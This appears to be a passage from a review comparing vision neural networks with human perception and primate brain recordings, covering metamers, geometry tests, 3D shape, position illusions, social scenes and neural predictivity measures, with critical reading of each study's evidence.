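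Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, applied 12 methods of making importance maps to 11 networks. Maps of the same network made with different methods differed far more than maps made with one method from separately trained copies of the network. A claim that a network "looks at" the background may therefore depend on the mapping method.

They also developed a behavioural test of the maps, in which they kept only the pixels that a map ranked highest and checked which images remained easy to recognise. In tests between networks, smoothed gradients had the highest average correlation of the 12 methods (0.73), although the worst method was close (0.66). They then showed people images masked according to the smoothed gradients of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people chose the correct object from two options 84% of the time,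 compared with 50% for guessing.

This result supports the kind of map that Linsley and colleagues used. It shows that the pixels ranked highest by one network's map are informative to people, but not that the network ignores all the others. It also doesn't show whether smoothed gradients work equally well for the hundreds of networks in the ClickMe comparison. Adversarial training directly changes how a network responds to tiny changes in pixels, so the high score of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 could partly reflect cleaner gradients rather than more human-like features.

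The human maps are also imperfect, because players have time to decide what would help a student and may not highlight everything they use to recognise an object at a glance. Among the 11 networks that Muzellec and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were still more similar to people on another measure, namely which images were easy or hard (a correlation of 0.90). The decline in the ClickMe scores is therefore reasonable evidence that gradient maps have become less human-like, but weaker evidence that recent networks rely on less human-like features.

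### Inputs that a model treats as the same

To recognise a word from any speaker, a system has to respond in the same way to many different sounds. Responding in the same way despite a change in the input is called invariance. Physically different stimuli that produce the same response are called metamers. The classic examples are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor.

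A researcher can search for a model's metamers by calculation, without guessing in advance which changes the model disregards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for vision and hearing:

1. Present a natural image or sound to the model and record the activations A at one stage.
2. Start with white noise in place of the image or sound, and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
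3. Leave the model's weights fixed and change the noise slightly, in the direction that reduces the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Repeat this for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum size of a step after every 3,000.
5. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's better than those of random pairs of natural stimuli do, and if the model assigns both to the same category.

Each stage receives only the output of the one before, so activations that match closely at one stage also match at every later one. Earlier stages can still differ, so a stimulus generated to match the original at a later stage can differ from it more.

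If the model has the same invariances as people, a person should recognise its metamer of a dog as a dog. Feather and colleagues tested for this recognition and did not require the metamer to look identical to the original. Recognition is an easier test for a model to pass, because people can notice many differences that do not matter for recognition, such as a change in lighting, and a model trained only to recognise objects need not preserve them.

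In the visual test, people saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. In the auditory test, they heard a two-second clip and picked the word spoken in the middle of it from a list of 793. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time in the first test and about 0.13% in the second. The auditory models were two networks trained to recognise words in speech, each with a first stage that imitates how the inner ear filters sound.

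People could recognise metamers from the models' early stages, which were close to the originals. Recognition fell from stage to stage, to near chance for the latest ones, in both vision and hearing. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise, although the models classified them the same way as the originals. When people misidentified the images, their answers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not simply resemble some other object.

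The result does not depend on training with labels, since metamers from four self-supervised vision models were just as hard to recognise at the final stages. Texture bias does not explain it either. Training on images with altered textures is known to make networks rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that metamers from networks trained this way were no more recognisable. A network can therefore become more human-like in its preference for shape without acquiring human-like invariances.

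### What makes metamers more recognisable

Adversarial training helped most, making metamers from late stages easier to recognise in every vision model that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. In the auditory models, adversarial training usually helped when the misleading changes were added to the sound wave, and helped more when they were added after the stage that imitates the inner ear. Even so, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

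Resistance to misleading changes does not seem to cause this improvement. Among adversarially trained vision models, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but one did much better on the metamer test. That version filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal maps, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The filtering made metamers from intermediate stages much more recognisable but did little for those from the final stages.

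Late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people. Across models and stages, other models largely recognised the same metamers that people did. The invariances that a model doesn't share with people are therefore often specific to that model, and adversarial training appears to remove some of them. In the hybrid-image test, by contrast, the networks' errors resembled one another more than people's errors did.

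People might also have invariances peculiar to each individual, in which case failing the test would not distinguish machines from people. Nobody can check this directly, because the synthesis requires access to every activation and weight. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design considerably reduced these invariances in models, so they are not an unavoidable part of recognition. This makes it plausible that people have fewer of them but does not prove it.

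The test is also more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A system that copied its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers without being able to recognise anything. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may differ from these models by keeping information that the models discard. A brain could represent a spoken word and the speaker's voice along separate directions, and so identify the word without losing the voice. The models in the study were trained on single tasks, which did little to reward keeping other information.

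The findings for hearing come from two network designs and clear recordings of speech, so they may not extend to music or everyday sounds. The stimuli were also artificial. Feather and colleagues note that on natural or nearly natural sounds, models trained to recognise speech, locate sounds or identify pitch behave like people in many respects. The auditory metamers were somewhat more recognisable to other auditory models than the visual metamers were to other vision models, perhaps because all the auditory models use the same imitation of the inner ear.

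### Measuring human metamers directly

Feather and colleagues started from a model's metamers and tested them on people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) start from a natural image and look for the point at which a person first notices a change. They use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to decide how to alter the image, and adjust the size of the alteration after each response. On each trial, a person sees the original and the altered image in random order, then sees one of them again and reports which one was repeated.

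The alterations affect texture-like statistics, which record how often pairs of the network's filters are active together, regardless of where in the image. Kamao and colleagues measured each alteration relative to how much the statistic varies across natural images. By this measure, people were less sensitive to changes in statistics from an early layer than from a late layer. The researchers conclude that the network matches human vision less well in low-level than in high-level processing.

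The two methods detect opposite kinds of mismatch, so this result need not contradict the metamer results, where the greatest differences appeared at late stages. Late-stage model metamers differ from the original in ways that are obvious to people but do not change the model's activations at that stage. The new method finds changes that people cannot see but that alter the model's activations. A network could have too many invariances at its late stages and too few at its early ones. The evidence for too few early invariances comes from a single network, and from statistics that leave out where things are in the image.

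## Geometry, 3D shape, position and social scenes

Besides recognising objects, people notice that two lines are parallel, that a chair seen from behind is the same one they saw from the front, or that two strangers are having a conversation. Training a network to label photographs rewards few of these abilities directly.

### Geometry and topology

In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published a test of geometric intuition that requires no schooling. Each of its 43 items covers a different concept and shows six images. Five share a property, such as parallel lines, and one lacks it, while other features vary. The participant picks the odd one out, so random guessing is correct 16.7% of the time.

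Dehaene's team gave the test to adults and children of the Mundurucu, an indigenous Amazonian group with little or no formal education. Izard and Spelke later gave it to Western adults and to children aged 3 to 6. Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), compared these groups with eight networks. They tested the networks zero-shot, counting as each network's choice the image whose last-hidden-layer representation was, on average, least similar to those of the other five.

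| People or network | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Western adults | 85.1 |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 48.9 |
| ViT | 46.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet, CLIP with a ViT | 37.8 each |
| Western children aged 3 to 6 | 37.7 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 33.3 |
| ALIGN | 24.4 |

The two vision transformers trained without text did better than the young children but far worse than the groups that included adults. ALIGN, which was trained on 700 million captioned images, was not reliably above chance. Wang and Varma suggest that adding language may reduce sensitivity to geometry. The evidence for this is weak, because the networks also differ in their training images, and CLIP with a ViT matched two of the three convolutional networks. Wang and Varma call CLIP and ALIGN vision-language models but used only their image networks, so the scores do not show how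 a chatbot would answer.

*Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to five convolutional networks and reported results for each class of concept. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of items.

| Class (example) | Items | ResNet-18 correct | Range across the five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
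| Topology (holes) | 4 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Euclidean geometry (points in a line) | 8 | 6 | 3–6 |
| Geometrical figures (circles) | 9 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Symmetrical figures (vertical axis) | 3 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Chiral figures (mirror images) | 4 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Metric properties (equal distances) | 7 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Geometrical transformations (shifts) | 8 | 1 | 1 |

People also find Euclidean geometry easiest and transformations hard. Mundurucu participants got 84% of the Euclidean items right but only 35% of the transformation items. The young children were above chance on all eight Euclidean concepts and on none of the transformations. Wang and Varma found correlations above 0.90 between the vision transformers' accuracy and the young children's across the seven classes. These correlations are imprecise because there are only seven classes, some with just three or four items.

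Training may explain the networks' trouble with transformations. Developers often train classifiers on altered copies of each picture so the network learns to ignore such changes. The odd image stood out more in ResNet-18's later layers for five of the seven classes, but less for transformations.

ResNet-18 was about as accurate as the young children, at 40% compared with 37.7%. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that even ResNet-18 did much worse than the children, but they compared its accuracy with 62.8%, which is the share of concepts (27 of 43) on which the children as a group beat chance. The networks' totals also appear slightly too high. ResNet-18's results by class add up to 16 of 43, or 37%. The reported 40% is exactly 18 of 45, which suggests that the total includes two extra items. Wang and Varma's totals also fit a test of 45 items.

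These results are relevant to a dispute about whether such concepts are innate or learned. Some networks acquire some of these concepts from photographs, so learning can produce part of this sensitivity, but children may acquire it differently.

Studies of vision-language models use prompts, so they measure only the models' answers. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) generates 100 trials for each of 37 geometric concepts, rather than relying on a single item per concept. It compares people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes the differences to the models' difficulty processing images step by step. A model that has a concept might also fail because it cannot mentally rotate a shape, so *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro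 on both Dehaene's original images and versions that control for rotation.

People recognize rotated shapes very easily. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people saw 60 pairs of characters from several scripts and judged whether one was a rotated copy of the other. They made no mistakes and typically took under three seconds per pair. The paper therefore attributes models' errors on this task to limitations in their vision rather than to ambiguity in the task.

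A model can represent the geometry of an image accurately and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested an illusion in which people misjudge where a line would go if extended. In the main image, the line is visible only inside a circle and points at the top dot in a column of 11. The 131 participants and all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, erred in the same direction. Yet linear probes of the image encoder in one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, recovered the geometry accurately. That model's error probably arises after the encoder, so the match with people's answers is poor evidence that it represents the line as people do.

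### The same object from different viewpoints

Pictures of one object from the front and the side can have less in common than pictures of two different objects from the same side. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this to test whether networks represent 3D shape. Each trial shows two views of one object and one view of another, and the participant picks either the odd one out or the matching pair. The more than 2,000 sets of images include everyday objects, such as chairs and cars, and invented shapes without names. Over 500 people completed 35,000 trials.

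The researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. People averaged 78%, while the best network, DINOv2-Giant, reached 44%. With three images to choose from, these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct. Noise in the human data explains little of the gap, because two random halves of the participants found the same trials difficult (a correlation of 0.93). Using thirteen times as many parameters raised DINOv2's score only from 32% to 44%. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, stayed near chance at every size.

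The networks' scores depend on both their activations and a small classifier trained on similar trials to tell "same" from "different". The networks therefore had more help than the people, who had six practice trials, but the people had time to look back and forth between the images. In earlier experiments, people who saw such images for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as vision networks. The gap may therefore come mainly from how people combine several glances, rather than from what they see at first.

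By 2026, one network had caught up with people. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, which learns to predict depth and camera positions from sets of photographs of the same scene. They gave it two images at a time and measured its confidence in its depth predictions, expecting low confidence when the images showed different objects. They took the image with the lowest-confidence pairs as VGGT's choice of the odd one out. VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5% without a trained classifier.

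The paper concludes that learning from multiple views is sufficient for human-level performance, but three other multi-view networks fell short of people. The comparison with DINOv2 also doesn't isolate the effect of multi-view learning, because VGGT processes a pair of images together and DINOv2 processes each image alone.

Many of the same trials were difficult for VGGT and for people. The researchers sorted trials into 30 groups by the network's confidence, and human accuracy rose from 63% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. People also took up to a second longer on trials that the network solved only in its later layers. Averaging over groups makes such relationships look stronger than they are for single trials. After the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation between the layer at which the network solved a trial and people's response time was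 only 0.16. They caution that this correlation may reflect how hard the trials are rather than a shared way of solving them, because people move their eyes around the images while the network processes them in a single pass.

Vision-language models perform more unevenly on 3D tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared 12 open-weight models and four frontier systems with people on 13 tasks. People did better on nine. The largest gap was on a task about how colours are distributed over a 3D structure, where people scored 93.3% and the best frontier system about 6%. But on a task that only required judging whether one column exceeds a threshold, the best open-weight model beat people by 26.7 points. The rank correlation between task difficulty for people and for models was close to zero, although 13 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

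### Where an object appears to be

People normally see an object where it is in the image, so a system that encodes either its image position or its perceived position appears to encode both. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used the motion aftereffect to separate the two. After people watch a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears shifted to the left.

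Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with three-second refreshers later. They then saw a stationary object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Across 40 images, their clicks shifted by 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. Their estimates were consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93.

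The researchers recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys and fitted a linear decoder to estimate an object's position from neural responses before any adaptation to motion. They then applied the same decoder to responses after adaptation. Rightward motion shifted the decoded position 0.71 degrees to the left, while leftward motion shifted it 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The claim that this area encodes perceived position therefore rests mainly on the result for rightward motion. It also assumes that monkeys experience the illusion as people do, because the monkeys did not report where they saw the objects.

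A standard image network cannot show the effect, because earlier images do not affect its activations. The researchers therefore made the responses of units in five image networks weaken over time, at rates taken from the monkeys' neurons. They also tested two networks that process sequences, SlowFast and ConvRNN, by showing them the drifting stripes before the object. The table gives the difference between the positions decoded after leftward and rightward motion. A positive number means the shift is in the same direction as in humans.

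| System | Difference (degrees) |
|---|---|
| People's reports | 0.33 |
| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 0.84 |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002 to 0.0018 |
| SlowFast | 0.019 |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016 |

SlowFast shifted in the same direction as people, but only about a seventeenth as much. The networks did contain information about position. Positions decoded from VGG-16 correlated with the true horizontal and vertical positions at 0.84 and 0.87, compared with about 0.60 and 0.68 for those decoded from the monkey neurons.

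When Yakubovskaya and colleagues transformed the networks' features in the way that adaptation had transformed the neural responses, the decoded positions did shift. This shows that the features can express the bias. It doesn't show that a network would develop the bias on its own, because the transformation came from neural data that already contained it. The negative result covers seven networks and does not include the newer self-supervised video models.

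### People interacting

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of people in everyday activities. At least ten people rated each video on each of eight scales, such as how far the people faced each other and whether they were communicating. The researchers tested 348 image models, eight video models and more than 20 language models. The language models received at least five captions for each video, written by a group of 150 people.

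For each rating, the researchers fitted a linear mapping from the activations in a model's best layer to the ratings of 200 videos, then predicted the ratings of the other 50. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings for the image model and the language model with the best overall averages.

| Rating | CLIP (image network) | MiniLM (captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
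| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| People facing each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Pleasantness (valence) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Intensity (arousal) | 0.39 | 0.68 |

With 50 test videos, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68, so many of the differences between these two models could be due to chance. Averages over groups of models are more reliable. Language models predicted joint action, pleasantness and intensity better than image models did, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the spatial ratings, object-directed action or communication. Many vision models reached the ceiling set by agreement between raters for features of the scene, but predicted the social ratings poorly.

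The language models had an advantage because a person had already watched each video and, as instructed, described its "actions and interactions". Their scores show that a short description contains much of the information behind the social ratings, not that language models perceive social scenes better.

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, looked for the information that the vision models were missing. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body in the same videos. These positions predicted how much people faced each other better than 99% of more than 350 vision models did, and predicted physical interaction better than 98% of them did. The advantage over the average model was statistically significant only for facing.

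Most of this information could be reduced to 12 numbers, which give each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions. The 12 numbers predicted five ratings almost as well as the full set of body points did, with correlations 0.03 lower on average. Without depth, the correlations fell by 0.29. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models' embeddings raised the average correlation by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communication. This is good evidence that most of the embeddings lack an easily readable code for 3D pose, but weaker evidence that people rely on such a code, because people can make a judgment without using the features that predict it.

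The newest video models have not closed the gap. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices about the 250 videos from 245 people recruited through a US university, with an average age of 19.5. Participants focused on what the people in the videos were doing. The study applied representational similarity analysis to 50 test videos, without a linear mapping, and reported squared rank correlations, for which the ceiling was 0.213.

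| Model | Score | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (captions) | 0.134 | 63% |
| X3D-M (video) | 0.124 | 58% |
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.086 | 40% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller version (video) | 0.058 | 27% |

The recent self-supervised models V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 both scored below X3D-M, a network from 2020. Garcia and Isik emphasise that no vision model matched the best caption model, MPNet, but X3D-M scored only 0.010 lower. In a separate estimate, the 95% interval for V-JEPA 2.1 alone ran from 0.016 to 0.080, so these data are too imprecise to show which of the two leading models is better. Every model tested, whether it received videos or captions, fell well short of the agreement between people.

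## Comparisons with brain recordings

Most of the comparisons so far used what people did or said. Brain recordings come mainly from electrodes in macaque monkeys and fMRI in people. These sources are rather different, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

### Fitting a model to a brain

The standard measure is linear predictivity, which is how well a weighted sum of a model's units predicts the brain's response to new stimuli. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, applied it to recordings from macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex:

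1. Average the responses of 168 recording sites to 3,200 images over 50 presentations, and keep only sites with reliable responses.
2. Give the same images to the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. For each site, fit one weight per unit, using four fifths of the images.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining fifth, and repeat until every image has been left out once.
5. Correlate the predictions with the real responses, correct for noise, square the result and average over sites.

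The fit in step 3 is called ridge regression. It minimises

Σ (response − weighted sum of activations)² + λ Σ weight²

where the first sum runs over images and the second over units. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. The correction in step 5 divides the correlation by a measure of how reproducible the responses are. If the correlation is 0.60 and the reproducibility is 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.67, and the model explains 44% of the variance instead of 36%. With fMRI, voxels take the place of recording sites.

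This method made neural networks the leading models of visual cortex. In 2013 and 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as IT neurons do. Linsley and colleagues recount that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. Self-supervised networks later succeeded too, which made it less clear which task matters. Models of simpler systems, such as the salamander retina, work well without training on any visual task.

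Neuroscientists then set up Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. Anyone can submit a model to be tested on unpublished data from dozens of experiments. If improving models' object recognition kept improving their predictions of neural activity, progress in AI would produce models of the brain as a by-product.

### The decline in macaque inferotemporal cortex

Linsley and colleagues tested this expectation on newer networks in two analyses of macaque data. The first used Brain-Score's IT data, which come from the same experiment that Yamins and colleagues used. Prediction improved with ImageNet accuracy until networks reached about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Prediction got worse among more accurate networks. The trend line follows the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, so a few models determine where it starts to fall.

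People submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often without saying how they trained them. The second analysis avoided this problem by using several hundred networks from a public library that implements them all in a standard way and fine-tunes each one on ImageNet. It also used new recordings, made while monkeys looked at different places in natural photographs, to measure how strongly each neuron responded to each part of the picture.

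On a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, 111 of these networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. As accuracy increased, the networks again predicted the neurons better at first and then worse. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 (2019). Before the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. After it, none of the properties the researchers examined, including size, depth, architecture and training data, explained why some networks predicted the neurons better than others.

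Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks have learned features that primates do not use, which fits their finding that networks' importance maps have moved away from human ClickMe maps. When they trained networks to match the human maps, the networks also predicted IT neurons better. This is fairly good evidence that a network's features affect how well it predicts IT neurons. It does not prove that a drift in features caused the original decline in prediction, because the training could have improved prediction without undoing whatever caused the decline.

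Another explanation is that the networks lack processing that the cortex does after its first response. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that 38 networks predicted IT responses better when the animals viewed images passively than when they performed a task. The difference was much larger for late responses, 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, than for early ones at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Feedback from other neurons has had time to affect the late responses, and most image networks have no feedback. Its absence could explain why the scores remain far below 100%, but not why they fall, since most older networks lack it too.

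Part of the decline could also come from the measure. A linear fit from one layer misses information that is spread over several layers or that a weighted sum cannot extract. Newer networks may hold more of their information in these forms.

The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that the share of variance in IT neurons that networks explain has stayed at about half for ten years. He also cites Gokce and Schrimpf, who found that training on more data kept improving agreement with behaviour while agreement with neurons levelled off. Even a plateau contradicts the expectation that better AI would automatically give better models of the brain.

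### Predicting the network from the neurons

Linear predictivity does not measure whether each of a network's units has a counterpart in the brain, so a network could predict every neuron well and still contain thousands of units without one. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested for such units in *Reverse Predictivity* (2026) by reversing the regression, using macaque IT neurons to predict each unit of the network.

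According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, cars and chairs, against indoor and outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects in other styles, including outlines and drawings. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between monkeys, however, worked about equally well in both directions.

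Electrodes sample only a tiny part of the cortex, so a feature may seem to be missing because no electrode picked it up. The comparison between monkeys partly addresses this problem. One monkey's recordings are just as sparse when they are used to predict another monkey's neurons, yet they do not fail in the same way. However, the electrodes in both animals were in the same region, so a network unit that IT neurons cannot predict might still have a counterpart elsewhere in the brain. The result shows that networks differ from IT cortex, but it does not show that the brain never uses these features.

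Network units that neurons predict well also seem more relevant to behaviour. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that a network's best-predicted units were better than its worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. Similarly, the monkey neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour. This may be because a strong signal about the object probably makes a unit both easier to predict from other recordings and more useful for predicting behaviour, whether or not the brain and the network use that signal in the same way.

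Mineault reports that adversarially trained networks have higher reverse predictivity. Adversarial training also made model metamers easier for people to recognise, so two very different tests suggest that it removes some of the features peculiar to a network.

Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry directly. They trained a self-supervised ResNet-50 with an added penalty that controls how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next:

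variance of component i ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the second component has half the variance of the first, and with α = 1.5 it has about 35%. In the networks with the highest values of α, the neurons explained 29% of the variance in the units, compared with 12% in the original network, so the asymmetry varies between networks.

But the change made the network worse at predicting the neurons. The researchers combine the forward score F and the reverse score R as 2FR / (F + R), and this combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that F fell from at least 44% to roughly 33%, a larger drop than the "modest" reduction the paper describes.

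It is also doubtful that the altered networks became more like the cortex. A higher α concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions, which leaves less to predict from the neurons. In the extreme case, a network whose units all repeated one signal shared with the brain would have excellent reverse predictivity but be a very poor model of IT cortex. The best combined score came with α between 1.2 and 1.6, although earlier work puts the value for visual cortex at about 1.

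A stricter test of a model is whether it can be used to control a neuron. Ordinary scores are a weak guide to this because, as *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* points out, the test images usually come from the same kind of set as the images used for fitting. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test based on images altered to drive particular IT neurons. Researchers have since used leading models to generate images meant to set a neuron's firing to a precise level, and recorded from monkeys while showing them the images. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well gave different results on this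 test.

### Tied models in human visual cortex

Models are also hard to tell apart by how well they match human brain recordings. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second video clips. They used responses to 1,000 clips to fit the models and responses to another 102 to test them. For each visual region, they used the layer of each model that best matched the region's responses to the 1,000 clips.

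The self-supervised V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores with both RSA and linear predictivity. In most regions, though, several other models were effectively tied with the best one, meaning that their average scores fell within its 95% confidence interval. The best models included versions of CLIP and the 3D network VGGT, which differ from V-JEPA 2 and from each other in design, training data and objective. The intervals are fairly wide because the sample was only ten people, so some of the tied models may not be equally good.

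Feather and colleagues propose that a model should match a brain as well as another brain does. How demanding this standard is depends on how researchers measure the match between brains. Höfling and colleagues did it in two ways, by comparing people in pairs and by comparing each person with the average of the other nine. The second gives a substantially higher standard, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scans. A model's activations have no measurement noise, so a model can meet the pairwise standard partly because noise makes one person's scans worse at predicting another's. This may help explain why the best models meet the standard with linear predictivity but not with RSA.

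Höfling and colleagues then added a test of how each region relates to the others, which they call alignment pattern analysis. For region r, they compute

pattern of r = [match(r in person A, region 1 in person B), …, match(r in person A, region 19 in person B)]

The researchers get the model's pattern by replacing person A's region with the model layer that best matches r. They then correlate the two patterns. Suppose that person A's V1, the first visual area, matches V1, V2 and a late object region in other people with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. A model layer with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 might tie for the best match to V1, but its pattern would correlate negatively with V1's because it scores highest on the late object region, where V1 scores lowest.

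The brain patterns were very consistent between people and differed from region to region. They also resembled the anatomical connections between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 people, although the resemblance was above chance in only six of the 19 regions. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models had the best standard scores but did poorly on this test in most regions. Requiring a model to tie for first on both tests eliminated most candidates.

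The reasoning behind the test is that features become more complex from early to late visual regions, so a good model of V1 should not predict late regions as well as it predicts V1. A layer that predicts every region may do so only because it contains a very wide range of features. Höfling and colleagues conclude that such a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a model of how the cortex works.

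The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large models trained on brain data. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026.

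### The dimensions that networks share with people

There is also evidence of real common ground between networks and the human brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined more than 200,000 dimensions, which were the principal components of layers in many networks. They gave each dimension two scores. Universality is how well other networks predict it:

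universality = median over other networks of correlation(dimension, prediction from that network)

Brain similarity is the same kind of correlation, but the predictions come from a person's fMRI responses, and the correlation is averaged over eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. As in reverse predictivity, the brain data are used to predict the model's responses, here with data from humans.

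| How the networks differed | Networks | Dimensions | Rank correlation between the two scores | After controlling for the order of the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random starting values, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number appeared in nearly all the trained networks, and the brain data predicted these best. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less well, so the similarity to the brain is partly learned. In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Distances between images in these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with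 distances between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA score with visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. RSA scores therefore depend mostly on what the networks have in common, which may help explain why such different models get similar scores. This dependence also makes a high score weak evidence for any particular design or training task. The scores still varied considerably between networks, so Chen and Bonner do not conclude that all networks are equally brain-like.

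These results agree with those from macaques more than they first seem to. Mineault points out that a model can share a small core of dimensions with the brain and also have many of its own, which barely affect variance-weighted measures because each accounts for so little variance. Both studies found many network features that brain recordings could not predict. The human result alone would be less convincing, because a voxel averages over neurons and can hide fine distinctions in their activity, but the much finer macaque recordings led to a similar conclusion.

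Brains and AI models may have learned their shared dimensions in different ways. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared human brain activity with the error signals that adjust a network's weights during training. The brain activity that matched these signals did not occur in the order or locations they would expect if the brain learned by a similar method.

A much larger comparison in people seems to contradict the decline found in macaques. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 630 networks matched fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Among the 594 vision models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53. At equal accuracy, transformers matched slightly better than convolutional networks.

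The two studies used different species and types of recording, and Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which involves no fitting, instead of regression. Both results could also be right, because a correlation over the whole range can be positive even if the scores fall among the most accurate models. The logarithmic curve that Shen and colleagues used to describe the relationship cannot show such a fall, because a logarithm never turns downwards. They interpret the correlation as evidence that training for performance makes networks more brain-like. That may be true over the whole range, but the correlation does not show whether it is true among the most accurate models.

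### Language models and the brain

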